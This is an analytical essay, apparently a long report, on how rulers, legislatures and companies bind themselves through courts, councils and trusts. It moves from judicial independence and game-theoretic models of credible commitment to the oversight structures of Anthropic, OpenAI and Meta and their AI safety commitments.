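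In Ecuador, for example, after opponents tried to impeach President Lucio Gutiérrez in 2004, he and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges and installed their own. When the new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, protests broke out, and Congress removed Gutiérrez in 2005. His fear of losing office gave him a reason to seize the court, and the public punished him for it only afterwards.

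Popova gives a general reason in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*. Close elections make more court cases matter to the government and each favourable ruling more valuable, but in a new democracy they do not give it more to lose by pressuring judges. She compared disputes over who could stand for parliament in Russia and Ukraine in the early 2000s. Ukraine's elections were more competitive, and its courts favoured pro-government candidates more heavily.

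The two countries differ in many other ways, and Aydın compares averages across countries instead of following each country over time. Still, both results suggest that the insurance theory holds best where a government cannot use the courts to win the next election.

### Fear of defeat or lack of votes

Even a government that does not fear electoral defeat may leave judges alone because it lacks the votes to act against them. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) argues that courts gain power when legislatures struggle to act.

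In their model, legislators who favour a reform can vote for it or leave it to a court that also favours it. Suppose a legislator gains 1 if the legislature passes the reform and she keeps her seat, 0.5 if it passes and she loses her seat, and 0.5 if the court introduces it. She loses 0.1 by voting for it, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a colleague whose support she needs will vote for it too. If she has a 90 per cent chance of re-election, she can expect 0.66 from voting for the reform, which is more than the 0.5 she would get from the court, so she votes for it. If her chance is 40 per cent, she can expect only 0.46, so she leaves the reform to the court.

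Boston and colleagues test the idea on up to 44 established democracies. Courts were more independent where legislatures were split among more parties and where seats changed hands more often. Large swings in party strength, which they used as a proxy for a change of government, had no clear effect. But the data on swings are 55 observations from 14 European countries, and they record election results, while the insurance theory depends on what the government expected beforehand. Boston and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the theory.

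All the tests are limited because nobody can observe a politician's private estimate of his chances of keeping office. Researchers usually substitute seat shares or past results. Davis (2025), in *The 'Case' for Independent Courts*, instead estimates the yearly risk of losing office in autocracies, where elections say little about a ruler's prospects. Even a perfect estimate would leave a second problem. Governments that fear defeat usually have thin majorities, which make it harder for them to attack the courts, so it is difficult to tell whether they leave courts independent by choice or because they lack the votes. The most informative cases are governments that expect to lose but have the votes to attack, and governments that expect to win but lack them.

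Written guarantees may help against a government with an ordinary majority, but a party with enough votes to amend the constitution can rewrite them. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), Melton and Ginsburg found that the only constitutional protections that made judges more independent in practice were the rules for selecting and removing them, and that these worked in combination. Careful selection does little if the government can dismiss the judges it dislikes, and secure tenure for judges chosen by one party protects that party's friends. This may be why Aydın found no effect from constitutional guarantees, since her index covered declarations of independence, judges' pay and the power to review laws, but not selection or removal.

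### Mexico removes its judges

In June 2024, Mexico's ruling party, Morena, and its allies won about 54 per cent of the vote for the lower house and 73 per cent of the seats. The Supreme Court had blocked several of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's plans the year before, including an overhaul of the electoral authority. In September, weeks before he handed the presidency to his ally Claudia Sheinbaum, Congress amended the constitution so that voters would elect every judge in the country. The amendment cut short the terms of sitting judges and reduced the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. It also created an elected tribunal that can dismiss judges, who cannot appeal.

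Morena was so dominant that it had little use for insurance and few rivals able to stop it, so both the insurance theory and the argument about divided legislatures predict its attack on the courts. Ingram's finding on ideology would have predicted the opposite, because Morena is a left-wing party.

The opposition came closest to preventing the change. Morena and its allies were three votes short of two-thirds in the Senate, but two senators elected for another party joined them and a PAN senator supplied the last vote. In November, seven of the eleven justices were ready to strike down parts of the reform, but Zedillo's reform thirty years earlier had set the threshold at eight. The peso lost about a tenth of its value within two weeks of the June election, partly because investors expected the reform. The government, which had just won in a landslide, went ahead anyway.

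Mexicans elected the new Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges on 1 June 2025. Turnout was about 13 per cent. Printed lists telling people whom to vote for circulated widely, and they included all nine winning candidates for the Supreme Court. The electoral tribunal voted three to two to reject a request to annul the result. The new justices took office in September 2025, and that November they ordered companies owned by Ricardo Salinas Pliego, a billionaire critic of the government, to pay large tax debts. Lower courts had already ruled against him, so the case is weak evidence that the new justices obey the government. A better test would be a dispute in which the law clearly favours the opposition.

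The PRI's insurance worked for a time, since the Court restrained the party that replaced the PRI in power. But the insurance could last only as long as no later government won enough votes to cancel it.

### Hungary and Poland

In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party, led by Viktor Orbán, won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution alone. It gave itself control over nominations to the Constitutional Court, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and took away most of its power over tax and budget laws. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them.

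No one inside Hungary could block these changes, so the European Union was the main body that could penalize the government for overriding the courts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the new retirement age in November 2012, and Hungary changed the law and offered compensation. By then the government had filled many of the senior posts. The EU later froze billions of euros in funding, partly over the courts. In December 2023, it released about €10 billion after Hungary passed some judicial reforms. The decision came the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The EU could bargain over whether to enforce the penalty, like the outsider in Schelling's house-buyer example.

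Voters ended Orbán's rule in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won its own two-thirds majority. Magyar called on the heads of the highest courts, whom Fidesz had put in place, to resign. His majority can reverse Fidesz's changes the same way Fidesz made them, so the restored courts will depend on the restraint of whoever next wins two-thirds of the seats.

Poland is a harder case for the insurance theory. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won a narrow majority in 2015 with less than 38 per cent of the vote, too few seats to amend the constitution. It had good reason to expect defeat, because Polish governments had often changed hands. The theory predicts that such a party would value independent courts. Instead, PiS and its ally, President Andrzej Duda, put PiS's candidates into disputed seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that might have struck down its laws. In 2017,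 PiS gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges.

In 2018, PiS lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. In October, about three months after the law took effect, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change and let the judges return. PiS complied and repealed the measure before the end of the year. The same tactic had largely succeeded in Hungary, where the court ruled only after other people had taken the judges' posts.

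The EU was less successful against a new chamber that disciplined judges. In October 2021, the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping it open, and the European Commission withheld money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In response, PiS closed the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with another that critics considered too similar.

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, but the new government under Donald Tusk has repaired only part of the damage. It lacks the three-fifths majority it needs to override presidential vetoes, and Duda blocked its main court reforms. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed, refused in November 2025 to promote 46 judges, some of whom had challenged the changes PiS made. In early 2026, he vetoed a bill on the judicial council.

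The judges PiS appointed can thus protect its policies while it is in opposition. A party that fears defeat may prefer loyal judges to independent ones, as the Federalists did in 1801. This worked better for PiS than for the Federalists, because Tusk, unlike Jefferson, could not get a repeal past the president. We therefore cannot tell from a party's fear of defeat alone whether it will make the courts independent or fill them with allies.

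### Pakistan's lawyers

In Pakistan, people with no formal power over the government made it politically damaging to override the courts. In March 2007, the military ruler Pervez Musharraf suspended Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry, whose court had begun to rule against him. Lawyers boycotted courts and marched in many cities, and the Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry in July. Musharraf declared an emergency in November and removed him again, along with dozens of other judges. But Musharraf's allies lost the elections of February 2008, and he resigned that August to avoid impeachment.

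The civilians who replaced him had promised to restore the judges, but they delayed. President Asif Ali Zardari agreed to restore them only in March 2009, when lawyers and the opposition began a march on the capital. The new government was as tempted to break its promise as the theory predicts a winner will be, and it kept the promise because of the threat of disorder.

That protection did not last. In November 2025, Pakistan's parliament passed a constitutional amendment that moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court, whose first judges the government chose. Two Supreme Court justices resigned in protest, but no protest movement as large as the one in 2007 stopped the change. The government needed the support of the army chief, Asim Munir, and the amendment gave him lifelong immunity from prosecution, so he did not have to rely on independent judges for his own safety.

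## Can a party with no equal be bound by an enforcer it created?

Pakistan's parliament moved constitutional cases from one court to another by amending the constitution. Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, argued that a supreme power can always make such changes. He defined the sovereign as whoever makes and repeals the laws, whether a king or an assembly. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes thought he was never subject to it, because "he that can bind, can release". McCallum's modern objection to delegation resembles this argument.

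Hobbes argues that a sovereign cannot bind himself by appointing a judge. The judge speaks with the sovereign's authority, so his ruling is really the sovereign's. If he can make the law mean something the sovereign does not intend, he has become the legislator. In *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes adds that a judge with power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign. Binding this second sovereign would require a third to punish him, and so on "without end". An enforcer is therefore either too weak to bind the sovereign or an unbound sovereign itself.

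The weak step is the claim that whoever can release himself is already free. A ruler who would be ruined by repealing a law is bound in the sense that matters to people who rely on his promise. Hobbes himself notes that kings sometimes accept limits to win a crown, expecting to recover the lost powers later. He thinks this is a mistake, because foreign states will support whoever holds them to their word. The Pope supported Archbishop Thomas Becket against Henry II over the liberties of the Church, which William the Conqueror had sworn to respect, and the French supported the barons against King John. Hobbes meant these cases as a warning never to give up power, but they also show that some sovereigns could not freely take it back.

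### Can a legislature bind its successors?

J. L. Mackie's *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) asks whether the British Parliament could forbid all future parliaments to nationalise the banks or to repeal that ban. If it can, later parliaments are not sovereign. If it cannot, the present Parliament is not sovereign, because there is a law it cannot make.

Mackie's solution separates the power to make ordinary laws from the power to decide what the legislature itself may do. If every parliament, now and later, has unlimited power over ordinary laws, today's parliament cannot take that power from its successors. It can bind them if it instead has unlimited power over the legislature itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later called the first arrangement continuing sovereignty and the second self-embracing sovereignty. Each is coherent, but no lasting institution can have both kinds of power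 without limit. It is therefore logically possible for a legislature to bind its successors, but whether an actual legislature can do so depends on what the country's judges and officials accept. British lawyers have traditionally held that each parliament is free to undo what earlier ones did.

In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the requirement itself. After an election, both houses passed bills to do both without a referendum. The courts blocked the bills, and in 1932 the final court of appeal in London agreed. The restraint held, but the judges were enforcing a higher legislature's law, a British act of 1865 that obliged colonial legislatures to follow their own rules on how to pass laws.

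Mackie also asked whether the British Parliament, which was sovereign in Australia in 1899, could pass laws that left it without that power by 1933. It did something close to this in 1931, when the Statute of Westminster declared that no future British act would apply to Canada, Australia or the other dominions unless they asked for it. Four years later, in a Canadian case, the British judge Lord Sankey remarked that as a matter of abstract law Parliament could still repeal this provision, but that "that is theory and has no relation to realities". Parliament arguably kept the legal power to release itself, but it was still bound because the Canadian judges, police and taxpayers who would have had to act on the repeal would have ignored it.

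A law restrains nobody for long unless people are willing to enforce it. Hobbes recounts that the Athenians once made it a capital offence to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis. Solon pretended to be mad and recited the proposal in verse to the crowd that gathered. The threat of death did not stop him, because the Athenians who had to enforce the ban chose to listen instead.

### Who guards the guardians?

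The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up Hobbes's endless series of judges in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Anyone who proposes a scheme that relies on enforcers has to explain why the enforcers will do their part. Adding another layer of enforcers raises the same question about the new layer.

A series of enforcers doesn't need anyone at the top if its members can hold one another to the rules. Suppose a court orders the release of a prisoner whom a minister wants to keep. The jailer obeys because he expects the police to arrest him if he refuses. The police would arrest him because they expect their commander to dismiss them if they didn't. The commander backs the court because he expects jailers and police to stop obeying him if he defies it. Each person obeys because he expects the others to. But if they all expected one another to side with the minister, each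 would do best to side with the minister too, even if the weapons and laws were the same.

Game theorists call each pattern an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applies this idea to a ruler and his citizens. The ruler respects limits only if doing so is in his interest, which requires that citizens would act together against a breach. They find this hard because the ruler can wrong some of them without wronging the rest.

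Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 8 a year if the ruler leaves them alone, and he has 2. If he robs a group, it loses 3 and he gains 2, because the rest is wasted. Resisting costs a group 1. If he tries to rob A, resistance succeeds only if both groups take part, in which case A keeps its property and the ruler ends up with nothing.

| The ruler tries to rob A | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
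| Neither group resists | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| A resists alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B resists alone | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B is always 1 better off this year if it stays out. A knows this and submits, so the ruler can rob A safely. Robbing both groups at once would be riskier, because each would have 5 if both submitted and 7 if both resisted.

B has a reason to help A only if it expects to need A's help later. Suppose that once B refuses, the groups never help each other again, and the ruler robs one of them every year. If he chooses the victim by coin toss, B loses 1.5 a year on average and will help A as long as its discount factor is at least 0.4. If the ruler favours B, and B expects to be robbed only one year in ten, it will help only if its discount factor is at least 0.77. If B expects never to be robbed, it never helps, so a ruler can escape restraint by convincing one group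 that he will never rob it.

A constitution that protects only one party gives the other no protections of its own to defend. *The logic of commitment* argues that the rule of law lasts longer where the law treats people more equally, because those who want it enforced depend on one another to enforce it.

The groups must also agree on what counts as robbery. A may regard a new tax as theft while B regards it as an ordinary tax. A ends up with 7 if it resists with B's help, 4 if it resists alone, and 5 if it submits, so it will resist only if it thinks the chance that B will join is above one in three. Suppose A puts that chance at one in five, then raises its estimate to four in five after a court publicly rules that the tax is illegal. A would now resist, and the ruler foresees this and drops the tax, so the court has restrained him even though it has no force of its own.

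A court can also help the ruler. If he controls the judges and they approve the tax, each group has less reason to expect the other to resist it. Hobbes's point that the sovereign appoints the interpreters of the law matters here because the groups need a verdict they both believe.

Groups seldom agree in calm times on which acts count as breaches. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often come out of crises, and one of his main cases is the English settlement after 1688. A crisis in which a ruler has wronged several groups gives each a recent reason to think it could be next.

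### Does the law itself do anything?

In the example, the court's ruling changed nobody's wealth, weapons or choices, and the numbers in the table stayed the same. It changed only A's estimate of what B would do. George Mailath, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite generalise this in *Laws and Authority*. A law is a set of words, and passing it adds no new action to those already open to citizens, police and judges. They could have done the same things without the law if they had held the same beliefs about one another. Kaushik Basu builds an account of law on this point in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). On this view, the law only selects among existing equilibria by drawing everybody's attention to the same one.

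Equilibrium selection can still matter a great deal. If the groups in the example are patient enough, being robbed every year and never being robbed are both equilibria, and a credible court may determine which one occurs. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that a legal order does not need a central enforcer, because ordinary people can do the punishing if some institution gives them a shared way to classify acts as wrongful.

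The sceptics' argument does, however, limit what a constitution can achieve. If there is no equilibrium in which the ruler is restrained, a constitution cannot create one, however well it is drafted and however independent the judges are. For example, if B expects never to be the victim, even the most respected court cannot get B to defend A.

One can object that founding an institution often does more than put words on paper. When Parliament chartered the Bank of England, it put a large store of credit in the hands of people who could withhold it, which changed what the Crown could do next. Basu could answer that the Bank's control of its money also depended on clerks and courts honouring it. Both points are right. The charter changed the Crown's options because enough people had their own reasons to go along with the new arrangement.

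### A council that can depose its ruler

Weingast describes citizens restraining an unwilling ruler, while Myerson (2008) explains in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* why a ruler might create his own restraint. A leader who wants power needs people to fight for him, and they will want to know that he will reward them once he has won and no longer needs them every day.

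In Myerson's numerical example, whoever rules an island receives 90 a year. Challengers arrive at random, on average once every five years, and the ruler must beat each of them in battle or lose the island. Each captain who fights for him bears a cost of 5 per battle. Everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The ruler and each challenger have 30 captains apiece, so each side has an even chance of winning. A captain will fight at these odds if victory brings him 2.5 a year. The ruler's 30 captains therefore receive 75 of the 90, and he keeps 15.

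After a victory, the leader is tempted to keep all the spoils instead of sharing them with his captains. Whether he does depends on what the captains can do when they meet and learn that he has cheated one of them.

| If he cheats, the captains can | Value to the ruler of paying | Value to the ruler of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fight in the next battle | 100 | 360 |
| Depose him at once | 100 | 0 |

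If the captains can only refuse to fight, a ruler who breaks his promise to pay them keeps the full 90 until the next challenger arrives, which is worth more than three times as much to him as a reign in which he pays. The captains foresee this, so none of them will fight for him. If a council can depose him, he pays and they fight. Just before battle, his prospects are then worth 50 (an even chance of 100), compared with nothing if he has no captains. A leader therefore gains by organising his supporters into a body that can depose him.

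A leader whose captains never meet does worse still, because he can cheat them one at a time. In the example, he cannot credibly raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. A council that can only refuse to fight increases that limit to about 16, and one that can depose him increases it to about 38.

A council with this much power might also demand more than it was promised. Myerson considers a council whose members insist on equal shares. They would admit fewer captains, since each newcomer takes a full share. Against rivals with 30 captains, they would want only 22 and would win fewer than two battles in five. Expectations again keep the council to the original bargain, because each captain keeps supporting the leader as long as he thinks the others will.

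This answers Hobbes directly, because a ruler can create an enforcer that really binds him, and can want to. But the council enforces only the promises made to its own members, so the island's farmers, who do no fighting, get nothing from it. The order of events also matters, because the leader agrees to the council before he wins, when he needs the captains. A ruler who was already secure and had no use for captains would not set up a council.

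### Why power is hard to sell

People with nothing to withhold might try to buy restraint instead. Suppose the islanders would produce 100 a year if the ruler left them alone. Because they fear him, they produce only 50, and he takes 30, leaving them 20. If he agreed to take only 40 of the 100, he would gain 10 and they would gain 40.

Daron Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why such bargains tend to fail. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will find an efficient deal. Here nobody can enforce the contract, because the ruler controls the courts. If he keeps his power, he can wait until the islanders have produced 100 and then take 70. If he gives up his power in return for a pension of 40 a year, the islanders can stop paying him, since he can no longer make them. Both sides see that whoever holds power after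 the deal will be tempted to break it, so the islanders go on producing 50.

Reputation, as in Barro and Gordon's model, could still sustain a gradual exchange if the ruler is patient, but only while the islanders can punish him by producing less.

### A ruler who needs nobody

All of these restraints depend on people who can hurt the ruler by withdrawing their cooperation. Captains can refuse to fight or turn on him, lenders can stop lending, and an election winner has to consider that a rival may govern next. The court or council makes it easier for such people to act together, but it cannot restrain the ruler without them.

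Myerson's model gives a way to measure how fast the restraint fades as a ruler becomes more secure. Take the weaker council, whose members can only refuse to fight. The largest share of his income that a ruler can credibly promise them is

(chance of winning with their help) × (yearly rate of challenges) / (yearly rate of challenges + discount rate)

If their help makes victory certain and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the shares are as follows.

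| Average time between challenges | Largest credible share |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 80 per cent |
| 20 years | 50 per cent |
| 100 years | 17 per cent |
| 1,000 years | 2 per cent |

A council that can depose the ruler at once protects his supporters even when he faces little outside threat. By Myerson's formulas, they would still receive about three-quarters of the income in his example if outside challenges almost never came, because they could remove the ruler themselves. A ruler without foreign rivals can therefore still be bound by his own army. If he could replace the soldiers with something that never refused an order, he would escape that restraint as well.

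Officials can restrain a ruler by refusing unlawful orders. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) argues that their willingness to refuse depends on what they expect from the next government. A government that respects the law will not enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts, so officials who expect such a government have less to gain by taking part in those acts. This argument loses its force when nobody expects the ruler to leave, and it does not apply at all if he can run the state without officials.

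Taxpayers restrain a ruler even if they have no organisation. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares a secure autocrat to a bandit who has settled down. Because he expects to tax the same people for years, he gains from keeping order and leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. An autocrat who expects to fall soon gains more by seizing what he can. Security therefore makes Olson's ruler gentler, whereas the ruler in Myerson's model keeps his promises because he could be removed. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different promises. Olson's autocrat protects his subjects' output because he takes a share of it, but he has no similar reason to honour a promise to a dissident or a pensioner. If his income stopped depending on his subjects' work, he would lose that reason to protect their output too.

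A state that nobody can resist may lose out in the long run. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, model a contest in which the state and civil society each invest in their own strength. When the two are evenly matched, each has to keep up with the other, and the state becomes more capable than a despotic one. A far-sighted ruler might therefore want a society strong enough to oppose him. But in the model, a state that starts far ahead of society stays ahead, and a ruler with no rival abroad has little reason to mind if his state is less capable than it could be.

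No ruler has been independent of all these people at once. Those who tried to escape one group usually came to depend on another. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them as soldiers, the Janissaries, who had no ties to the old nobility. In 1622 the Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II, who was believed to be planning to replace them. There is therefore no record of how a ruler behaves when he needs nobody, and the theory gives no reason to expect an enforcer to bind him.

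A ruler with no equal might still keep his word because he wants to. Hobbes thought sovereigns were subject to the laws of nature, which come from God, although no human judge could enforce these laws against them. People who rely on a ruler's conscience are trusting his character, and a court adds nothing to that except perhaps a reminder of what he promised. A "ruler" is also rarely one person. If a committee of seven holds all the power and any four members can remove the others, the members can enforce promises to one another, much as Myerson's captains do. Outsiders benefit only if enough members care what happens to them.

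The ruler's remaining option is to stop being a party with no equal. Mackie thought it made sense to say that a mechanic had built a machine he could not control, and found a difficulty only when the maker was supposed to be omnipotent at all times. A ruler could likewise give another body the means to remove him, in a way he could not take back. He would have to do this while he still wanted to be bound, and the new body would have to be strong enough to resist him if he changed his mind. Hobbes would then ask who binds the new body. The ruler could bind it if he kept enough strength to remove it in turn.

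## Have AI companies bound themselves to anyone who can overrule them?

A company that promises to hold back dangerous AI models benefits immediately. The promise attracts careful staff, reassures customers and may persuade governments to leave the company alone. But once such a model is ready and rivals are close behind, the company can gain by breaking the promise and releasing it. Some AI companies have therefore given a separate body power over them. How well this binds a company depends on what power it gave up, who can take that power back and how easily, and whether anyone has tested the arrangement.

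### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against investors' returns. In 2023 it set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust can choose and remove a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

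Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, divides the votes among several classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| T, a single share | The trust | A majority of board seats, currently four of seven |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other directors |
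| A | The public, and the founders themselves | The other 49.9 per cent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence decisions mainly through the directors they choose. Anthropic must also notify them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

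Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Because the trust had not filled the seat, its directors could have lost a vote to the management they were supposed to oversee.

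In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can take away its power by changing its terms without the trustees' consent. They call this a "failsafe" and say that the required majority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and commitment matters more. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

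This objection was hard to judge while the details were secret. loops found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

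If he is right, how hard an override would be depends largely on the employees. Many of them joined because of the company's stated mission and might refuse to help the founders abandon it. But the employees also have a lot of money at stake, as do the founders. By the figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder owns about 1.4 per cent of the company, or roughly $21 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, although each has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

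The founders' special share expires once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, while the trust's has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust may therefore be better protected once the founders have left.

The trustees' independence in practice is a separate problem. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company cannot decline to reappoint them, though they must consult it about appointments. In August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a job like that has a reason not to annoy the company.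 In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust has never publicly removed a director or opposed the company's management, so nobody knows what would happen if it did.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

The board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested its power to overrule management in 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still had full legal control of the business that had grown inside it. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors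 who had removed him left the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

Nobody had the legal power to reverse the board's decision, but the board gave way because the company was worth little without its staff, who sided with Altman. In Myerson's model, a council can depose the ruler because its members are the captains he needs to fight for him. OpenAI's board had the right to depose its leader, but the staff the company depended on were not on the board and did not support it. Many of them also owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. Employees with a vote like Anthropic's can therefore side with a chief executive against the enforcer as easily as they can protect the enforcer.

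OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It could not go ahead if the attorney general of California or Delaware objected, because they oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring that followed in October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. A safety committee within the foundation can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments, including one that the business's directors will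 consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

The attorneys general differ from the other enforcers in this section because OpenAI did not create them and cannot dismiss them. If OpenAI broke its undertakings, they could take it to court. They can protect the foundation's powers but cannot make the foundation use them. Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and quotes the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill, who thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote there.

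Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a financial stake in the company it oversees. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a halt that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity.

Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. The safety committee has to step in to stop a release. This might be easier than dismissing Altman was for the old board, because a court can order a company not to release a model but cannot order hundreds of engineers to keep working for it.

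### Meta's private court

The Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the closest thing in the industry to a court. It began hearing cases in 2020, and its members include lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta has promised to carry out the board's ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta is only required to reply publicly.

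Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million at first and another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore cannot cut off the board's money the day after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more when the money runs low. This gives the board some reason to avoid antagonising Meta.

A 2023 case shows the difference between the two powers. The board ruled that Meta should have taken down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to follow the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

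In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board could not block either change. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing them "hastily" and asked it to study their effect on human rights. Meta can accept rulings against it on individual posts because it writes the rules that the board applies. Similarly, Japan's Liberal Democrats could leave judges alone in tax cases because they could change the tax law.

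The board can also help Meta avoid blame for divisive decisions. Legislators sometimes leave such decisions to judges for the same reason, and Facebook did much the same when it referred its January 2021 indefinite suspension of Donald Trump to the board. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and sent the choice of penalty back to Facebook. The ruling showed the board's independence, but Meta could easily accept it.

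### Promises with no enforcer

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release more capable models until it had safeguards to match. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help in making biological weapons, and required stricter precautions at each one. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the trust, which had not yet chosen a majority of the directors.

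The board used that power several times. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the share filing, where Anthropic will let in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

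Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, publicly defended it. One of his reasons was that a pause by one careful company would do little good if less careful ones carried on. He also argued that the old policy had put pressure on Anthropic to find that its models were below the thresholds, because a finding above one could force it to stop.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. They also pointed out that even while Anthropic's promises were in force, outsiders could not check whether it was keeping them, and they wanted independent audits like those of company accounts.

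Whether this was time inconsistency depends on what Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023. If it learned something new about how pauses or safety tests work, it had a reason other than temptation to revise the policy. But competition was foreseeable, and an unconditional promise to pause matters most when rivals do not pause. Karnofsky's point about pressure is the stronger of the two, but it is only a reason not to let a company judge its own compliance. An outside judge would deal with that problem without weakening the promise. Walsh found a similar problem in central banks, where a banker who can set the standard for her own performance will choose one that suits her.

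### Evaluators who can only report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has taken on part of an independent enforcer's role by reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. METR can say publicly that a report is unconvincing, but cannot make Anthropic add safeguards or hold back a model.

METR also depends on the company for access, and a company that disliked METR's findings could share less next time. When a review draws on the company's unpublished material, readers have to trust METR's account of it.

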